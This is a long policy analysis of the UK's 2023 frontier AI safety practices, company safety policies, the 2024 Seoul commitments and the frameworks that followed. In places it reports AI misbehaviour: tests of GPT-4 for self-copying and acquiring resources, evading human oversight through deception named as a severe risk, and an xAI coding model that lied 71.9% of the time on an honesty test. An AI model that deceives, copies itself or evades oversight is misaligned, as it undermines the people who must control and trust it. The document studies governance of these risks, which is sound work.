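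Officials listed eight practices for security, more than under any other heading, and expressed the fewest doubts about them. They could draw on decades of experience in protecting computers, buildings and secrets, and they referred firms to existing guidance from two British security agencies. They warned that AI systems have weaknesses of their own, but most of the eight practices would also suit a bank. The number of practices under a heading therefore seems to reflect how much people already knew about the subject. It is a poor guide to how much of the danger lies there, and officials never claimed that it was a good one.

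Including unproven practices is defensible. A firm that tests a model badly may still find something alarming, and officials also asked firms to help improve the tests. Without the unproven practices, the catalogue would have been mostly about security.

Most of the practices are written as commands, such as "Implement model input and output filters", while the reservations about them appear in the surrounding paragraphs. Anyone who copies out only the 42 practices gets a checklist without the reservations. Within days, a group of researchers had turned the catalogue into a spreadsheet for scoring the companies.

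### Where alignment appears

None of the catalogue's processes or 42 practices deals only with alignment. It appears mainly in three places, usually under the name "controllability".

On evaluation, UK officials asked firms to test whether a model tends to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. Their example was a model copying itself onto other computers, which they described as a capability. But a model might be able to copy itself and never try to, or try and fail, so testing whether it can provides little evidence of what it tends to do when nobody has asked.

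Misalignment is also one of eight kinds of fault that outsiders might report, along with bias, leaks of private data and poor performance. It is one of ten suggested research topics too, along with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and online crime. Officials suggested that firms describe a model's controllability when they release it. Firms' main technique for making models behave as intended was then to train them on human judgements of their answers, which the catalogue lists under preventing misuse.

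A firm could do everything in these passages and still have a misaligned model. It would have run tests, accepted reports and paid for research, but it could do all of that even if the research failed.

A government discussion paper published the day before warned that models might exceed human control. Two of the leading developers, asked for their safety practices, replied partly by explaining what they didn't yet know how to do. OpenAI (2023) wrote that current alignment techniques depend on people being able to supervise AI, and "will not work for superintelligence", because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It had given itself four years to solve the problem and planned to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 for the work. Google DeepMind wrote that alignment failures might lead models to take harmful actions that nobody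 intended, and that designing frameworks to manage the risks of future models posed "significant, open scientific challenges".

### What the firms wrote back

The replies differed most on responsible capability scaling, because only Anthropic had published a policy on it. The other firms described plans, committees or past work.

Google DeepMind was considering a system that would put each model into a risk category before training, by comparing it with similar models already categorised. The firm would apply the mitigations for that category, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to go to an expert committee. The design is promising because the safeguards would stay on unless someone made a case for removing them. Google DeepMind thought the models of the time were unlikely to need such a system.

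OpenAI was still writing its Preparedness Framework, but it described the testing of GPT-4 in some detail. Outside testers had compared the model with ordinary search engines as a source of information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and found that it sometimes shortened the research by several hours. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to let someone build such a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at doing so.

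These findings are more informative than most of what the firms offered, but OpenAI did not say what result would have made it hold GPT-4 back. A reader can't tell whether the company would still have released the model if it had saved the testers several days instead of several hours.

Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most capable models and referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models above a certain level of capability before release. Reaching that level triggered a review but did not commit the firms to stop. According to OpenAI, the board made decisions only about deployment, not about whether to train a model. Microsoft also repeated its support for government licensing of highly capable models, which no practice in the catalogue requires.

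Meta (2023) gave no thresholds. Under capability scaling, it wrote about its experience, its research teams and the White House commitments. Its whole answer on monitoring for misuse was "See response above", which referred to a section on reporting faults. In at least four sections, it wrote that the White House commitments reflected things it had been building into its products for years. If so, the commitments had changed little at Meta. It also reported testing whether its models could help people produce weapons and said the findings were "marginal and were mitigated", but it did not describe what the testers had asked the models to do.

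### Scoring the replies

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the replies with the catalogue. They left out Inflection, which the government's announcement on the day had also omitted. The 15 scorers included researchers from Cambridge and Oxford and specialists in AI regulation and security. Zach Stein-Perlman, who later assessed the White House promises for Transformer, was a co-author.

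A firm got two points for each of the 42 practices its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

| Firm | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data controls, where it wrote about users' data and not training data in general |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling, where it had not published a policy |
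| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling, where it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling, where its policy was unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Model reporting, where it did not mention model cards or commit to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, and misuse |

The differences among the middle three are meaningless, since one percentage point is less than one point out of 84. The gap between them and Meta is more informative. A reply so vague that the scorers answered "maybe" to all 42 questions would have earned 50%, slightly more than Meta got. Meta scored low partly because it publishes its model weights, which removes many of the usual ways of preventing misuse. A firm can block an abusive customer who uses its model over the internet, but it can do little to stop someone who has downloaded a copy.

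Like the later study of the White House promises, this review measured what firms wrote. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought Anthropic had misunderstood the question about data, so the points it lost there may reflect the misunderstanding as much as bad practice. They called their work a rapid review and invited others to put different scores into their spreadsheet.

The scoring also gave every practice the same weight. A firm earned two points for "Conduct research to advance AI safety", as many as for being ready to pause when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. All six firms met the research practice, and the researchers suspected that officials had worded it too broadly. Alignment is only one of ten topics suggested under it, so a firm could presumably earn both points without researching alignment.

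Capability scaling accounts for seven practices, or 14 of the 84 points. A firm that scored zero on all seven would do no risk assessments, set no thresholds, have no plan to pause and let nobody check. If it had full marks on everything else, it would still score 70 points, or 83%, which is higher than Anthropic and every other firm in the review.

No real firm is likely to be so lopsided, and any other set of weights would be open to dispute. Someone worried mainly about theft would give more weight to security, and someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would give more to evaluations and pausing. Officials had not ranked the practices, so equal weights were the obvious choice for a quick review. But in a total, a high score on one practice offsets a low score on another, even though excellent watermarks do not make up for having no plan when a model turns out to be dangerous.

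The marks for individual practices are more useful than the totals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues named two of the several practices that no firm met. One was letting outsiders examine training data and sharing the results of the firm's own checks. The other was preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including being ready to withdraw a model quickly or restore an earlier version. No firm did particularly well at sharing information with governments.

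Withdrawing a model quickly is mostly an engineering and management problem. A firm has to keep the old version ready, decide who can order the change, warn its customers and rehearse. For a model that people reach over the internet, this requires no scientific discovery, so its absence from all six replies suggests that firms hadn't adopted the practice, or at least hadn't thought to mention it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) included a question about successful tests of a full rollback within the previous 12 months. That question is better than the one the scorers had to work with because it has a yes-or-no answer.

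The researchers who scored the firms needed a standard to compare them with, so they used the catalogue, which was a list of options. They described it as 42 best practices that firms "should be following", although officials had said that there were no best practices for frontier AI yet.

### How high a threshold

Anthropic had the highest total score and did particularly well on capability scaling, but firms got credit for having thresholds whether or not the thresholds were any good. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares Anthropic's scaling policy with the British guidance. It concludes that the policy's thresholds were probably too high, allowing too much risk before stronger safeguards became necessary.

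The think tank IAPS looked at how much risk other industries accept. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Judging by the literature, the maximum tolerable rate for events of that size was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or between one every 10,000 years and one every ten billion. "Broadly acceptable" rates were generally a hundred times lower. Under its policy, Anthropic sorts models into AI safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. IAPS tentatively suggested using the broadly acceptable range for the level 3 threshold and the maximum tolerable range for level 4.

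It also recommended that Anthropic define risk in absolute terms. Anthropic's thresholds referred to an increase over the existing risk, and the same relative increase can add very different amounts of risk. Doubling a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophe adds one in a million, while doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance adds one in a hundred, an increase that no other industry in the comparison would accept.

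The proposed range for the maximum covers a factor of a million, so two firms could both follow the advice and accept very different levels of risk. It's also doubtful that anyone could measure the risk from a new model precisely enough to tell whether it exceeded one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar valves, but nobody has records like that for frontier AI. Still, the comparison is valuable because it addresses how much risk is acceptable, a question the catalogue left to the firms. The think tank thought that a government or industry body should eventually standardise the answer.

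The think tank's other criticisms were easier to act on. British officials had asked firms to alert the government whenever a model reached a threshold, but Anthropic's policy did not say when it would report a risk it had found, except in one narrow case involving another developer. The think tank also wanted outsiders to review Anthropic's test results and check whether the tests worked.

### Whether a firm could follow the list and still be unsafe

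Just before the summit opened, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much harsher assessment, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (Soares, 2023). The institute is a non-profit that has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares found most of the nine processes fine. He thought security, reporting and red-teaming were worth having, and that evaluations might at least show sooner that development had to stop. But he considered none of the firms' policies close to adequate and wrote in the comments that he would give every company an F.

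Soares thinks that nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and that current methods of building AI will probably never achieve it. If he is right, there is no responsible way to scale these systems. Even if a firm tested its models, protected the weights and published everything the government asked for, each new model would still bring disaster closer. Soares also objected to the phrase "identify and address the emerging risks" because it suggests that firms will notice problems and fix them as they go along, when the right conclusion might be to abandon the whole approach.

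He wanted governments to do what no company policy could, such as limiting the computing power that developers use and monitoring the chips. He also proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate how likely each firm was to cause a catastrophe, so that governments could decide whether to let it continue. The catalogue does recommend outside audits and evaluations, but these would check a firm's tests and procedures rather than estimate this risk.

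Soares and his colleague Matthew Gray, who read the replies more closely, also ranked the six firms. Soares put Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal and otherwise agreed. Both rankings are close to the one in the Cambridge-led review, apart from OpenAI's position. The reviewers disagreed profoundly about how safe the companies were but agreed fairly well on their ranking. A ranking is weak evidence about safety, since all six firms could be far below an adequate standard.

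The best reply, from a commenter on Soares's post, described policies like Anthropic's as conditional pauses, in which a firm stops until it has met a safety standard and then continues. A firm that meets the standard early never has to stop, so it has a reason to start the safety work as soon as possible. The standards for more dangerous models can come later, when people know more about them. The post *On the UK Summit* called the publication of the policies an excellent development, because outsiders could now compare firms and press them, or governments, to do better.

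Another commenter accepted the definition but thought it too favorable to Anthropic. The company had promised that, before training beyond a certain point, it would improve its security and define the next, more dangerous level of capability. It could keep the second promise just by publishing a definition, so that condition may speed up useful work but will never make the company stop. The same commenter objected that such policies let firms continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, whereas other high-risk industries usually have to show that a product is safe.

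The first commenter agreed that the burden of proof should probably fall on the developer, but objected that the evidence of safety might come only from building the larger model. The catalogue partly answers this with a practice that puts the burden on the firm to justify a training run to the government beforehand, for which officials suggested using results from smaller models as evidence. If governments had made that one practice compulsory and set a standard for the justification, they would have met part of Soares's objection.

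A conditional pause works well against carelessness because it gives a firm a reason to do what it already knows how to do, and to do it sooner. It doesn't resolve Soares's objection, because he denies that anyone has a standard that would make the next step safe. A catalogue like this could prevent a good deal of harm if he is wrong about the science, but could at best provide a warning and some extra time if he is right. The government published it without taking a position on that question, and a firm's score doesn't help settle it.

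### Who was at the summit

Other critics thought the summit had invited the wrong people. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. They complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They argued that it focused on speculative, distant dangers from systems built by the same companies that now wanted to shape the rules, while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithmic decisions.

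The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* had promised a "globally representative group" that included civil society. Some critics did attend, including Amba Kak, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and who spoke on the second day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she argued that data, computing power, talent and money had accumulated in a few companies because regulators had acted too late. She also objected to the assumption that AI must keep getting larger, because larger models increase dependence on the few firms that control chips and data centres.

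The catalogue's acknowledgements give the letter some support. Officials thanked four Oxford academics and nine organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had carried out the survey of 51 experts. The organisations were mostly research institutes and think tanks, and none was a trade union. Different contributors might well have produced a different list. The catalogue does mention bias, unemployment and the views of affected communities, but mainly as subjects for firms to study. It gives the people affected no say over whether a firm goes ahead.

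### The disputed promise to let governments test models first

On 2 November, the last day of the summit, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Britain's new AI Safety Institute would do the testing. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted the same day that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

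The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, is vaguer than the announcement. In it, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recognised the importance of collaborating on tests. The participants agreed that models should be tested both before and after release. No company promised to hand over a model, and the text sets no date or minimum period for testing.

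The statement also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models developed in its country. Most of the companies present were American, so on a literal reading the US government was mainly responsible for arranging the testing of their models, and the British institute could only ask to test them.

AI Safety Newsletter, citing Politico, wrote that by the following spring only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

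If Prime Minister Sunak accurately described a private agreement, these firms broke a promise. If the chair's statement was the whole agreement, they endorsed an aim and then did not act on it. The second reading fits the published evidence better, but the firms benefited from the first. Sunak had told the world that they would allow testing before release, and a company that never meant to allow it could have corrected him.

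Google DeepMind did not always give early access either. In August 2025, TIME confirmed that the company had not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). A spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) reports that the lawmakers who complained about the release relied on the commitments Google had signed in Seoul. The Bletchley statement contains no promise by Google that they could have quoted instead.

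Early access would have been only as useful as the tests themselves. When the government set up the institute, it warned that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards worked. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Firms therefore remained responsible for that decision even when they gave the government early access. Hersey (2025) observed in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that, in September 2025, no rulebook yet required them to give that access.

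## The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the frameworks that followed

When the next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the dispute over early testing had already given people a reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether such promises were enough, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

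Those agreements included the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed. Nine had already made the White House promises. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes statements from companies and outside experts welcoming the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, was pleased but added that the promise "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

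### What the firms signed

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The pledge therefore included a duty to report, which most of the White House promises lacked.

The text, which AGORA reproduces in full, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first five fall under Outcome 1, on managing risk. Firms commit to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They will set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and say what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). In the extreme, this includes not developing or deploying the model. They will also keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

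Outcome 2, on accountability, has one paragraph (VI). In it, firms promise to keep the first five commitments and to give people the responsibility and resources to do so. Under Outcome 3, on transparency, firms promise to publish how they are carrying out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information (VII). They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved (VIII).

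The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in these paragraphs, and three of those uses concern the role of outsiders. Firms should, as appropriate, consider independent evaluations, take advice from their home governments on thresholds, and share confidential details with trusted bodies. In practice each firm judges what is appropriate, so a company could keep most outsiders away from its decisions without clearly breaking the agreement.

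### The White House list under a new name

Before the numbered paragraphs, the signatories also affirm that they will implement eight "current best practices". These are the eight White House promises, in the same order and often in the same words, but with most of the detail removed.

| White House promise, July 2023 | "Current best practice", May 2024 | Detail that the drafters dropped |
|---|---|---|
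| Red-teaming by staff and independent experts | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | The list of dangers to look for, such as self-copying and discrimination |
| Sharing information about risks | "Work toward information sharing" | The forum that each firm had to set up or join |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for them | Limiting access to staff who need it |
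| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Give third parties an incentive to find and report flaws | Bounties, contests and prizes |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | Help users tell whether AI made audio or visual content | Watermarks, and tools for checking an item's origin |
| Publishing reports on models | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Results of safety evaluations, and effects on fairness and bias |
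| Research on societal risks | Prioritise research on societal risks | Protecting privacy and children |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Help with the world's greatest challenges | Helping students, workers and citizens |

In July 2023 the White House text described red-teaming and other model evaluation methods as an open area of science. Ten months later, the Seoul commitments listed red-teaming first among the best practices and dropped that reservation, treating the older practices as settled. They did mention "the evolving state of the science", but only as a reason why firms might change their approaches to the new duties in paragraphs I to VIII.

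Red-teaming wasn't common practice in the form that the White House had asked for, and Wang and colleagues later gave firms low scores for it. That counts against calling it "current best practice", even if the phrase is read charitably to mean only the best that anyone can do at the moment, whether or not it works.

### One threshold, from definition to remaining risk

Paragraph II has no counterpart on the White House list. It commits a firm to say in advance which risks it would find intolerable, explain how it decided, and give specific examples. British officials had suggested thresholds as an option in their catalogue the previous autumn. In Seoul, sixteen firms promised to set thresholds for which it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed one.

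OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how much the Seoul commitments leave to each company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the definition in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021.

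OpenAI chose the danger, the type of user, the year and the word "meaningful" in its framework, and other companies made different choices. Microsoft's High level also covers help that lets an expert build a new kind of weapon. Google DeepMind asks whether the help would add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

OpenAI compares every model with what was available in 2021, so small increases in help add up across releases. If a firm instead compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, ten releases in a row could each add a little help without any of them counting as meaningful.

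Next, the company needs a test, for which it chooses the task, the volunteers and the judges. Suppose it recruits 40 novices and asks them to plan a harmless task that requires similar skills. Twenty can use the model, and the other twenty have only the tools available in 2021. Five succeed with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about one time in five. The company must decide whether to treat this result as crossing the threshold, pay for a larger trial or rely on cheaper written tests.

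If the company decides that the model has reached the High level, its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Suppose it builds a filter that stops 98% of dangerous requests. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Blocking suspicious accounts would lower that chance. The company decides how good the filter has to be, whom to hire to attack it, and what counts as "sufficiently".

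Some risk remains, and paragraph IV allows the firm to proceed only if it assesses that this is below the threshold. Here the method runs into a difficulty. OpenAI's threshold is a capability, and a filter does not change what the model underneath can do. It changes how many people can use the model to do harm. To say that the remaining risk is low enough, the company would need a limit on risk itself, for example on expected deaths per year:

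*people who try × share who get past the safeguards × added chance of success × deaths per attack*

Suppose 100 people a year try to use a company's model to carry out an attack, one in 50 gets past the safeguards, the model raises each of those people's chance of success by one in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000. The model then adds an expected 100 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 20, deaths a year. Nobody has good data for any of these four numbers. Even if the company knew all four exactly, it could not work out from the Seoul text whether 20 deaths a year was tolerable.

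It would have to answer that question itself, and the people who build the product may make the final decision. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it, a power the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

There is a reasonable case for leaving thresholds to the companies. Gallagher sets it out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* before arguing against it on behalf of The Midas Project. The argument is that the companies understand their systems better than anyone else and that ordinary regulation can't keep pace with them. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A company can drop a bad threshold of its own within a month,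 while one in a statute may last for years.

The first argument for giving governments a role is that the people at risk are not the people who profit. In the example above, the company collects the revenue and strangers face the 20 expected deaths, some of them in countries where the company has no customers. Even if the company weighed the revenue against the deaths honestly, it would still be trading other people's safety for its own income, and few people would accept this from the owner of a chemical plant.

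Aviation regulators decide how much risk is acceptable instead of leaving that to manufacturers. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Some experts the OECD consulted doubted that anyone could set such a limit for AI, because the systems keep changing and have many uses, and there are few records of past accidents. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

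The firms' expertise is mostly in measurement. It helps them estimate whether a model would cause 20 deaths a year or 2,000, but it doesn't entitle them to decide that 20 is acceptable. The OECD's experts made a similar point. They described thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and thought that such answers were full of value judgements, which precise numbers could hide.

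Gallagher's model for dividing the work is American financial accounting, in which an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit. She also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would set the outcomes, then license and oversee private bodies that compete to develop the technical methods.

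Governments could set risk limits badly. A government that favors its own companies may set a lenient limit, and a limit on expected deaths is of little use while nobody can estimate them. Capability thresholds are more practical for now, since outsiders can run the same tests as the firm. If several governments agreed on even a crude threshold, a company could no longer gain an advantage over its rivals by choosing a more convenient definition.

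### What became of the governments' thresholds

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they aimed to have proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

Michelle Donelan, still Britain's Technology Secretary, said that companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers named two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-copying. They had not agreed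 on a threshold for either.

The OECD followed up with a survey of experts and a public consultation. At the Paris summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The participants noticed that firms were choosing similar dangers for their thresholds, and warned against groupthink. They also discussed the difficulty of translating a limit on risk into a limit on capability, which is the problem in the filter example.

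The OECD's account of the meeting contains no proposed threshold. It ends with open questions, including how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers therefore had not done their part of Donelan's division of labour by the time the companies' part was due, and the only thresholds in use were those that companies had written for themselves.

### Who published a framework

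Three days before the deadline, the UK government added four companies to the list, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the four as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The Midas Project (2025) checked the original sixteen companies soon after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six of them an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B−. xAI was among the ten even though it had published something.

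METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By December 2025, METR counted twelve, all from signatories, with ten from the original group and two from the four that joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other eight signatories.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
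| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

This explains why other counts differ. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight firms that failed to honour the pledge, including IBM and Samsung. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only the six in the bottom row.

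The Future of Life Institute checked nine large developers up to 3 June 2026, though no complete count from that year has replaced METR's. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had never signed the commitments.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, partly because China already regulates advanced AI. That may be a good reason for a Chinese company not to sign, but it's a poor excuse for not publishing after signing, and it doesn't apply to Mistral or Inflection. A firm might also argue that its models are too weak to count as frontier AI, but the signatories promised a framework by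 a set date and made no exception for firms that had fallen behind.

The pledge probably caused some of the growth from three policies to twelve, since it gave companies a public deadline. It can't explain all of it, because Anthropic had already published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed later that year, and companies willing to publish a framework are also more likely to sign a promise to do so.

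xAI had the most drawn-out record of the companies that did publish. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, missed that too. xAI (2025) dated the finished document 20 August.

Stelling and colleagues noticed that specific capability thresholds in the draft were missing from the final text. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, between the two versions, and its results on hacking tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't say whether those results led to the removal. Outsiders can't find out, which is a good reason to want thresholds written down before the test results are known.

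### Disputes over late reports and broken rules

The signatories had also promised to report publicly on their models and to explain how outsiders help to assess them. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the best-documented dispute over these promises. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, begins on 25 March 2025, when the model became available to everyone for free. Google published nothing that day about the model's safety testing. About a week later, its head of product for Gemini said that there was no model card, the usual safety report, because Google considered the release "experimental".

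A six-page card followed on 16 April and did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April without naming any. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, Google told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

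PauseAI argues that Google explicitly broke paragraph VIII when it would not tell reporters whether governments had been involved. Google's silence was contrary to the paragraph's purpose. But the paragraph sets no deadline for the explanation and does not ask for a separate one for each model, so Google can say that it complied five months later. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google for changes that would settle such arguments: treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish reports on a fixed timetable, and name the testers and the dates of their tests.

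OpenAI had a better defence under the wording of the Seoul commitments when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in the same year. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI probably did not breach them. Like the White House scope clause, this limit leaves out a model that very many people may use.

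xAI published no report at all when it released Grok 4. It didn't answer questions from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, but its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Testing without reporting may protect the public to some extent, but it is not what xAI signed.

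Later disputes concerned whether firms obey their own frameworks, as paragraph VI requires. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do.

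In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. They may well be right, but no independent body was responsible for settling the question, and the model was already on sale.

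The same month, Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", and Gallagher's colleagues asked where those evaluations were. Google first said that its tests of the older model covered the update, then said that it had run additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspected that users had been using that model all along.

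The Seoul text also allows firms to change their frameworks instead of breaking them, if they publicly explain why. All five frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared that November carried dates later than the February deadline, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and the middle of 2026. Frequent revision is desirable in a young field, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision reflected learning or backsliding.

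### What the frameworks contain

Publication is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check, but it reveals little about what a firm has committed to. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had published documents without them, although thresholds were paragraph II's main addition. Cohere's framework covers harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. The company declined to cover nuclear weapons or self-copying AI because it considered the research on those risks methodologically immature. This is a defensible scientific position, and the Seoul text gives no grounds for rejecting it because each signatory decides which risks are severe.

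Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe their standard as aspirational, and firms lost marks for phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

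The grades assess the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, had given Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta scored higher on this measure than on AI Lab Watch's because its framework made more explicit promises.

The peer ceiling, as the researchers call it, is a more useful figure. It combines the best score any firm achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which would score 54%.

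| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is tolerable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

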